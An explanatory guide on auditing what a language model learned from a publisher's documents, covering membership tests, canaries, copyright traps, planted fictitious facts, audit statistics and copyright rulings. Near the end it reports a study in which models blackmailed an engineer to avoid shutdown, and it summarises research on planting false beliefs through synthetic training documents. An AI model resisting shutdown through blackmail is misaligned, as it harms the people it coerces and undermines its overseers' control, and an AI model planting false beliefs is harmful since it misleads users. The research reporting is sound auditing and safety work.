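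Retraining a model on other material can avoid leaking anything about the port. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored models' performance after unlearning. An auditor could therefore retrain the model on questions about control documents and then test it on the port's figures. The auditor would still need the unexposed model, because this training could also improve guessing.

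### When retraining recovers nothing

Deeb and Roger also tested whether retraining could find facts they had hidden. They taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of those birthdays by changing only the second half, so the stored facts stayed in place. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays dropped to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

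The test sometimes recovered less. When the researchers taught a model the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. If the original model scored close to 100%, a model that had never learned the birthdays would have about the same recovery rate. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. They also warn that if unlearning suppressed each fact in a different part of the model, reteaching some facts would not bring back the rest.

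Nobody has shown that the test works as well on a model that fails to recall an obscure fact as it does after unlearning. Unlearning suppresses many facts in a similar way, so reversing it for some can restore others. A model that saw the port's report once may instead have a faint trace of each figure, and retraining on 160 of them might not strengthen the other 40. A rise beyond the unexposed model's is therefore evidence of stored knowledge, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model did not learn the report.

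## Planting known facts to obtain ground truth

Many of the tests described so far work best with a closely matched model that wasn't trained on the documents, and no such model exists for a commercial chatbot. A publisher that plans ahead can do without one by picking a detail at random from a list of alternatives and planting it in its documents before publication. It can later check whether the model is more likely to give that detail than the alternatives it didn't pick.

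### The missing comparison

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains why an ordinary membership test is no substitute for planting facts. To prove that a model trained on its report, the port authority would have to show that the test has a low false positive rate, which for a single report is the probability that the test would flag a model trained on the same data without the report. Measuring that rate would require training many such models, and the authority has neither the developer's data nor the money.

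Researchers usually run the test on control documents instead, but that only measures how often this one model gives other documents a suspicious score. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, half of all models trained without the report would happen to predict its text very well, but none would predict the controls well. The false positive rate estimated from the controls would be zero, although the true rate is 50%.

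Comparing documents from just before and just after the training cutoff reduces the differences in date. But the developer may have copied the port's website a year before the cutoff, in which case the documents assumed to be in the training data are missing from it.

Holding back some documents comes closer, but publishing a document also affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained without her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles about them. Similarly, if the port authority published a random half of its reports, newspapers would quote only that half. A model trained only on the newspapers would then assign those reports a higher probability than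 the unpublished ones.

The argument rules out a guaranteed error rate, which matters most in court. Carefully controlled results are still evidence, especially for documents that few people quote, such as dredging tables.

### Canaries and exposure

A canary is a random string that an owner plants in a document in order to test for it later. Suppose the port authority generates 1,024 random codes, draws one by lot and prints it at the bottom of its web pages. After a new model appears, the authority ranks all 1,024 codes by the probability the model gives them. At most *k* codes can be in the top *k*, so for a model that never saw the drawn code

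false positive rate ≤ k / number of candidates

This bound needs no unexposed model, but the owner must draw the code at random, with every candidate equally likely, and nothing else in the training data may depend on which code the owner drew. A meaningless string visible only to web crawlers meets the second condition far better than a famous character's name.

Unlike the decoys in a figure probe, the candidates don't have to be equally natural to the model. A model may give much higher probability to codes with repeated digits, but the random draw is unlikely to have picked one of those codes.

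*The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a measure of how well a model remembers a canary:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

Exposure here is measured in bits and does not mean presence in the training data. If the drawn code ranks first among the 1,024, its exposure is 10 − 0 = 10 bits, and the p-value is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. If it ranks 32nd, the exposure is 5 bits and the p-value is 1/32. In general, the p-value is 2 to the power of minus the exposure.

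Jagielski (2023) points out in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that a canary the model has not memorized still has an exposure of about 1 bit, because it ranks in the middle on average. The average exposure over many such canaries is slightly higher, about 1.4 bits, because a few rank near the top by luck. The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, so 10 bits is the best possible score with 1,024 candidates but unremarkable with a billion.

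As in the figure probe, ranking can detect memories that are too weak for the model to produce the code when asked. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of canaries in fine-tuned models, therefore uses both tests.

### How many repetitions detection takes

Mapmakers have long added fictitious streets to their maps to catch people who copy them. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens. They generated nonsense sequences of 25, 50 or 100 tokens and inserted each into one book, up to 1,000 times. For non-members, they used sequences generated the same way but never inserted. The table gives the AUC of their best overall test, which compares the model's loss with that of a reference model.

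| Trap length | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Training went through each book twice, so it included the most frequent traps about 2,000 times. Adding a thousand 100-token traps roughly doubles the length of an average book in the study. Novelists are unlikely to accept that, but a website can hide the traps from readers. Meeus and colleagues put one in an invisible part of a web page, and a standard crawler collected it.

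A publisher with many documents can use fewer copies of each trap by pooling the results across documents. Suppose 50 documents each contain their own 100-token trap, repeated 100 times, and the scores separate these traps from 50 unused ones with an AUC of 0.64. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, z is about 2.5 and the p-value is about 0.006.

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) used one mark for a whole collection. Their first kind of mark is a random string at the end of every document. The second replaces some letters throughout the text with lookalike characters that have different computer codes, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". A random number determines which letters change. In both cases, the test compares the model's loss on the chosen mark with its loss on many other marks the owner could have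 drawn.

In small models trained on 100 million tokens, marking more than about 200 documents hardly improved detection, but using longer strings continued to help. More training data made the marks harder to detect, while larger models memorized them better.

To test a much larger model, Wei, Wang and Jia looked for random strings that were already in its training data. BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, had trained on discussions that contained hashes, long random-looking codes that programs compute from files. It reliably assigned higher probability to the real hashes than to random ones when the real hashes occurred at least 90 times. Some of the longest hashes were easy to detect after 12 occurrences, but shorter ones took more than 100. Two long hashes that occurred many times gave weak results because most of their occurrences were in a single document, so a publisher should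 spread a mark over many documents.

BLOOM needed far fewer copies than the model trained on the traps, probably because BLOOM is more than 100 times as large and was trained on about an eighth as much text. But the figure of 90 copies comes from one model and a lenient threshold of two standard deviations.

Another kind of watermark subtly favors a random "green list" of words throughout a text. According to Zhang and colleagues, tests can detect it when as little as 5% of a model's training text carries the mark. That share may be realistic for fine-tuning, but no single publisher supplies 5% of a large model's pretraining data.

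### Deduplication and filtering

Developers usually remove duplicates from their training data, which threatens any mark that depends on repetition. Most compare whole documents, so the same code at the bottom of two different reports would survive. Some also remove repeated passages within and across documents, which could leave only one copy of a trap, too few for any of the tests above.

*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly from one another, so that a search for exact repeats misses them. This can work because models also learn from imperfect copies, as the experiments with damaged texts showed. Filters for text quality may still remove fuzzy traps, and a developer who looks for traps can remove them. Look-alike letters are easy to convert back to normal ones.

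### Facts about invented entities

A publisher can also plant a fact. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) describes watermarks made of ordinary sentences about things that don't exist. These sentences resemble the surrounding text, so filters are less likely to remove them than to remove random strings, and their wording can vary from document to document. After the developer has turned the model into an assistant, the publisher can ask it about the invented entity, without needing token probabilities.

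The random draw works here too. Suppose the port authority invents a lighthouse museum and randomly picks ten facts about it, each from four options. A chatbot later answers seven of the ten questions correctly. A model that never saw these facts has a one-in-four chance on each question, whichever options it prefers, so its chance of getting seven or more right is 0.35%. Singh's LeakScale experiment also used answers that nobody can derive.

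Unlike random codes, invented facts can mislead people. A port authority can't put false statistics in its annual report, and a chatbot that learned about an invented museum might recommend it to tourists. The authority would have to put invented facts on a separate page, and testing a model on them would then show only whether it knows that page.

### Texts inserted a known number of times

Researchers who train their own models can plant far more and count the copies. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They trained one model in each pair on ordinary web text alone. The other model's training data also included book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts, each randomly assigned to appear between 0 and 256 times. The researchers first removed web documents that matched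 the inserted texts, so the counts are close to exact.

The table shows how well the plain loss separated inserted texts from those assigned zero copies, in the larger model trained on more data.

| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from obscure books | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Invented biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
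| MMLU questions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Because the researchers assigned the texts at random, these AUCs reflect only training. The simple test again barely detects a single copy, but it is nearly perfect at 64 copies.

Other tests needed different numbers of copies. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies clearly lowered the loss, but exact continuation improved only at 16. With 16 copies of a biography, the same model filled in a missing detail almost perfectly when the prompt included the rest of the biography, but did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same gap in smaller models.

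Paraphrasing helped again at high numbers of repetitions, where an 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrased biographies answered more name-only questions than one trained on exact copies. But a model trained on reworded MMLU questions still failed the originals. How easily a model learned a fact also depended on the type of detail, such as an email address or occupation, so an auditor who finds that a model knows one figure from a report can't assume that it knows another.

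A single copy sometimes raised accuracy on test questions, including a set of short factual ones, but Schaeffer and colleagues' models needed about 100 copies to reproduce long mathematical solutions.

These numbers depend on the rest of the training data. The same number of copies had a weaker effect on a model trained on 500 billion tokens than on one trained on 100 billion. The finished model did not retain the copies when they all came in the first quarter of training, but it retained more than usual when they all came in the last quarter. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble models. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies in Hubble would correspond to 480 in Llama 3, although larger models need fewer copies.

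### Recited or used

A model that can repeat a planted fact might not use it for anything else. *Believe It or Not* examined this with 24 false statements, some plausible and some absurd. For each one, the researchers had a language model generate roughly 40,000 documents that treated the statement as true, such as news articles and textbook chapters. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

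One model learned that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The trained models applied most of the false facts in such tasks. They also mostly kept to these facts when told that they had been fine-tuned on something false, and when another model argued against the facts for four turns. Models that were only given a false fact in their instructions used it in tasks but often gave it up under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept facts given in the prompt, and these beliefs were also weaker under push-back than those from training on documents.

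Training was less effective at planting absurd statements. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. In a smaller model, linear probes could tell most planted falsehoods from true statements. They failed on the most plausible falsehoods, which were all the invented events from after the model's training cutoff and three of the five from before it. The probes may have detected the synthetic documents' unusual number of words expressing surprise, so their success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the other falsehoods.

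Plausible planted facts are a reasonable way to test an audit method, because a model appears to store and use them much like other knowledge. But a model is unlikely to learn a report that appears once in pretraining as well as a fact planted with 40,000 documents.

### Documents that changed a model's conduct

Developers also plant documents to influence how a model behaves. Anthropic has written a "constitution" that describes how its model Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about this constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They tested the models in invented scenarios, including one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although neither the constitution nor the stories dealt with this scenario.

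Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. They found that models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less often. They take this as a sign that the models had partly absorbed the content. The correlation is weaker evidence than the drop in blackmail, because training on more documents could improve recall and conduct separately. Part of the improvement also came from the stories, which cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 when added to the other documents. A model can imitate a well-behaved character in a story without knowing the constitution.

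The models also remembered less and invented more when the researchers trained them on the same content rewritten as conversations. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a finished commercial model, gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. An auditor who asks only about Claude could therefore overestimate how far the documents shaped the model's own answers.

### Publishers who planted nothing

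None of these tests can help a publisher whose documents contain no random choice. The port authority can't draw 1,023 alternatives to its dredging figure afterward, because it didn't choose the real figure at random. It can only check whether its documents already contain some usable randomness, such as randomly generated reference numbers repeated across many pages, or a list of questions that somebody shuffled before publication.

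When there is no such detail, Zhang and colleagues accept proof only if the model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage from a short prompt. The experiments with deleted texts showed that even this can't establish whether the model learned the passage from the original or from a near-duplicate.

The authority can still put a code in its next report. A later model that recognizes the code must have trained on a marked page or a copy of one, but the code can't be used to measure what today's models learned from the reports already published.

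## Carrying out an audit and reporting its result

Suppose the port authority has published 200 documents over ten years, including traffic bulletins, dredging records and annual reports. It wants to know what a commercial chatbot learned from them. The authority planted no codes in the documents. Before it tests anything, it has to decide which claim it wants to support, because evidence for one claim may not support another.

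An audit report could claim that the documents were in the training data, that the model has stored their wording, or that the model knows their facts. Someone choosing between chatbots might care more about a fourth claim, that training on the documents raised the model's score on a benchmark, such as one with questions drawn from port reports.

| Claim | Suitable test | Access needed | Main source of false positives | Main source of false negatives |
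|---|---|---|---|---|
| The documents were in the training data | Dataset inference with randomly withheld controls | Token probabilities | Controls that differ in date or topic | Too few documents, or too few copies in training |
| The model has stored their wording | Completion of long, unusual passages | Text output | Formulaic passages | Refusals, output filters and short prefixes |
| The model knows their facts | Perturbed-figure probe, also run on control documents | Text output | True figures that look more natural than the decoys | Facts the model learned but can't recall when asked directly |
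| Training on them raised a benchmark score | New questions of the same kind, also put to unexposed models | Text output | New questions that are harder for the suspect model alone | New questions so similar that the advantage carries over |

The authority can't see the chatbot's token probabilities, so it tests the second and third claims. An exact completion would also support the first claim for a single document, provided no other copy of the passage exists.

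### Checking the records first

If the training data is public, as it is for OLMo 2, the auditor can search it for distinctive sentences from each document. The auditor has to search the final version of the data, since the developer may have filtered out some documents before training. A match shows that the text was in the data, and the number of matches shows how often, but neither shows whether the model learned anything from the document. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because a search for exact phrases misses translations, paraphrases and damaged copies.

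For a closed model, the auditor can look for the documents in public web archives that developers commonly use. A match shows only that the developer could have obtained the document.

The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks developers to name only the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, and smaller companies can list fewer. A port's website is unlikely to be on that list even if the developer copied all of it. The developer could also have taken the pages from a ready-made public collection, which it reports by name without listing the domains.

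Developers don't have to list individual works, and the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rule, doesn't check whether a developer used a particular work. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell owners on request whether they trained on content from a given domain. The authority should ask anyway, because a "yes" would be better evidence of exposure than most tests provide.

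*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five public summaries as of January 12, 2026, none from a major developer. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

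### Controls, sample and thresholds

A summary must give the date the developer last collected training data, which helps an auditor find documents too new for the model to have seen. But the port authority has better controls in 160 unpublished internal bulletins and dredging records from the same ten years. The authority should check why it held them back. If they cover accidents or unusual traffic, their figures may be harder to guess than the published ones, and the comparison would exaggerate how much the model learned.

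The auditor sets aside 20 documents from each group to try out prompts and excludes them from the final test, leaving 180 published documents and 140 controls. For each document, the auditor lists the figures that qualify for the figure probe and draws two at random, because picking them by hand would favor the memorable ones. The auditor then gives each figure nine decoys and picks one unusual passage per document for the completion test.

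Before the final test, the auditor writes down the prompts, the number of attempts, the rules for excluding items and the result that will count as positive. Otherwise, the auditor could keep trying new versions of the test until one gave a positive result. If each of 20 independent versions has a 5% false positive rate, the chance that at least one gives a false positive is 64%. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on evaluating language models, recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance for safety tests, and the same reasoning applies here. The survey also cites a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

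The authority's plan allows 100 attempts per passage in the completion test. A match counts only if the model reproduces the next 50 tokens exactly and no other copy of the passage is found online. The figure probe is positive if the model ranks the true figure first more often for the published documents than for the controls, and the difference is significant at the 5% level.

### How many questions the audit needs

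Suppose the authority wants to be able to detect a 10-point gain over the guessing baseline. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the number of questions needed about each group of documents is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where *p₁* is the expected accuracy on the published documents and *p₂* is the baseline. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the baseline is 40%, as it might be with four options, n is about 385. With ten options and a baseline of 15%, it is about 247. The same 10-point gain also corresponds to less knowledge when the baseline is lower. Corrected for guessing, it means that the model knows 17% of the facts in the first case and 12% in the second. The ten-option probe therefore detects a smaller amount of knowledge with fewer questions.

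Two figures from the same document are not fully independent. The usual correction multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where *m* is the number of questions per document and *r* is the correlation between them. With two questions and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.1, and the authority needs about 272 questions from 136 documents in each group. It has 180 and 140, which is just enough. A 5-point gain would take about 900 questions per group before this correction, more than its documents can supply.

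With an unexposed model, the test would need fewer questions, because both models could answer the same ones. Suppose that only the audited model is right on 18% of the questions, and only the unexposed model is right on another 8%. The gain is again 10 points, but about 200 questions would be enough to detect it.

### Testing a commercial chatbot

Without token probabilities, the auditor has to estimate them by repeating the same prompt, which works poorly for rare outputs. If the chatbot never completes a passage in 100 attempts, the auditor can be 95% confident only that its chance of completing it is below about 3% per attempt. Ruling out a chance of 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts. The figure probe is more practical, since it takes 6,400 queries per wording to test 640 figures.

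If a provider no longer offers prefill, the auditor can only ask the chatbot to continue a passage, which makes a failure even harder to interpret. The forced-choice test avoids this problem because it uses an ordinary question.

Providers also change their models. If the auditor tests the published documents in March and the controls in May, an update in April could create a difference unrelated to exposure. The auditor should use a dated version of the model, mix the two groups of questions in random order, and repeat a fixed set of questions at the end to check that the answers haven't changed. It also makes sense to run older models soon and save their answers, because a provider may withdraw the model needed as the unexposed comparison.

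Sending the control documents to the provider can make them unusable for later audits if the developer trains on its users' conversations. The European template asks developers to disclose whether they train on those conversations.

Web search can make an audit meaningless, because a chatbot that looks up the port's dredging record while answering may give the right figure without having learned anything from the record in training. A current lawsuit shows how easily retrieval can be confused with training. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, alleged that Google had trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Szpunar advised the EU's Court of Justice that nothing supported the assumption that Google had used the articles in training (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The chatbot had presumably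 retrieved them from the web when users asked.

The auditor should therefore use a version of the model without search, if the provider offers one, and check that search is off by asking about something the authority published that morning. A correct and specific answer means that search is still on. The authority can also check its website's logs for visits from the provider, but a lack of visits is only weak evidence that search is off, because a search system can keep its own copies of web pages.

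### Combining the evidence

Suppose the auditor also runs a text-only membership test that catches 20% of members at a 5% false positive rate, and that each document had a 10% chance of being in the training data to begin with. Of 1,000 such documents, 100 would be members, and the test would flag 20 of them. It would also flag 45 of the 900 non-members. A flagged document is therefore a member with a probability of 20/65, or 31%. The same calculation in odds is

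odds after the test = odds before × (share of members flagged / share of non-members flagged)

or 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, which is again 31%. A negative result lowers the probability only from 10% to 8.6%.

The starting probability matters as much as the test. If it were 50%, perhaps because the developer had confirmed scraping the port's website, the same positive result would raise the probability to 80%. The auditor should report the factor of 4 separately so readers can apply it to their own starting probability.

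If a second test with the same error rates also flags the document, you can multiply the odds by 4 again, to 16/9 (a probability of 64%), only if the two tests' results are independent among members and also among non-members. Scores computed from the same token probabilities, such as the loss and Min-K%, don't meet this condition. A formulaic bulletin that the model never saw can have both a low loss and few very improbable words because its wording is easy to predict, so both tests will flag it.

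Suppose both tests flag 18% of members and 4% of non-members. The combined factor is 18/4, or 4.5, which raises the probability only to 33%, so the second test adds almost nothing. The auditor can estimate how often both tests flag a non-member by running them on the control documents, but estimating how often both flag a member requires documents known to be in the training data.

Tests that use different kinds of evidence can also share a source of error. If a newspaper printed a long extract from a dredging record, a model trained on the newspaper but not on the record itself might both complete the passage and know a figure from it.

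### Testing many documents

If none of the 180 documents was in the training data, a test with a 5% false positive rate would flag nine of them on average. To keep the chance of even one false positive at 5%, the auditor can divide the rate by the number of documents, which gives about 1 in 3,600 for each. But with 140 controls, the lowest p-value a document can get is 1/141, when it scores above all of them. Reaching 1 in 3,600 would take about 3,600 controls.

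The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged documents, for example to 10%. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p ≤ 0.10 × position in the list / number of documents

and flags that document and all those before it. With 140 controls, at least 13 documents would have to outscore every control before the procedure could flag any documents with the smallest possible p-value.

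The auditor may do better to estimate how many documents were in the training data without naming them. If the test flags 21 of the 180, or 11.7%, the estimated share of members is

(11.7% − 5%) / (20% − 5%) = 44%

with a 95% interval from about 13% to 76%. About 16 of the 21 flagged documents would then be members, although the auditor couldn't tell which. The interval would be wider still if it included the uncertainty in the test's two error rates. The 20% is especially doubtful for a commercial model, because the auditor has no confirmed members on which to measure it.

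### Reporting the result

Suppose the chatbot ranks the true figure first for 91 of 360 figures from the published documents (25.3%) and 42 of 280 from the controls (15.0%). The difference is 10.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 17 points after allowing for two figures per document. Correcting for guessing gives an estimate that the chatbot knows about 12% of the published figures. In the completion test, it reproduces two passages exactly, but both come from a safety notice that the auditor then finds on other websites.

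The authority can report that the chatbot knows some of the facts in its documents, and that the documents are a likely source because the auditor excluded figures that appeared elsewhere online. But the developer might have used sources that a web search doesn't cover, such as a private database of shipping statistics. The authority can't report whether the chatbot has stored the wording of documents found only on its own website, because failed completions are only weak evidence that it hasn't.

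The report should give the model version, the dates, the settings and the full results of every planned test, including negative results. It should also list any analyses the auditor added after seeing the data. Publishing the questions would let others repeat the test, but developers might train later models on them, so the authority could publish a random half and keep the rest private.

### Evidence for a copyright claim

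A court may need different evidence than a researcher does. In the United States, proving that a developer trained on a work may not be enough to win a copyright case. In 2025, two federal judges in California held that training on copyrighted works was fair use, which requires no license, although one stressed that the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their works.

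US courts have not yet decided whether a model is itself a copy of the works it has memorized. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that courts will treat a model as a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this outcome unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law. Lemley has represented defendants in some of the cases they discuss, though they report that he had no clients as of July 2026.

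An auditor shouldn't treat memorization as a yes-or-no matter. A passage that a model completes half the time from a short prompt is presumably easy to extract. If the probability is 0.1%, the threshold in the study of 200 books, the auditor needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of at least one match. An audit for use in court should therefore report how much text the auditor supplied and how many attempts each match took.

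Two European rulings in November 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies. In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the model and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. It said "it can remain open how memorization works in detail", according to the translation in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the evidence concerned ChatGPT's output, and that the court had to assume what this revealed about the weights. But a long, exact completion of unpredictable text is good evidence that the model stores it, even if nobody can locate it in the weights.

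The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) reports that the High Court found, on the evidence before it, that the model's weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The tests in an audit can't show where a developer trained its model, so they could not have supplied that evidence.

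The rulings are less contradictory than they seem. Mondaq's *German and UK Courts Diverge on Whether AI Models Infringe Copyright* notes that the two courts saw very different evidence about how easily prompts could extract the works, and that German and British law define reproduction differently. Neither ruling is final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the German case as pending at a higher court, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

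Knowledge of facts matters much less in such cases. In the Like Company case, Szpunar advised that the EU's special right for press publishers protects how an article is expressed but not the facts it reports, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He also considered that the EU's exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works. His opinion doesn't bind the court, which has yet to rule.

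The port authority's results would therefore do little to support a claim that the model contains a copy of the port's documents, but the 10-point gain could still justify asking the developer to disclose whether it trained on the port's website.
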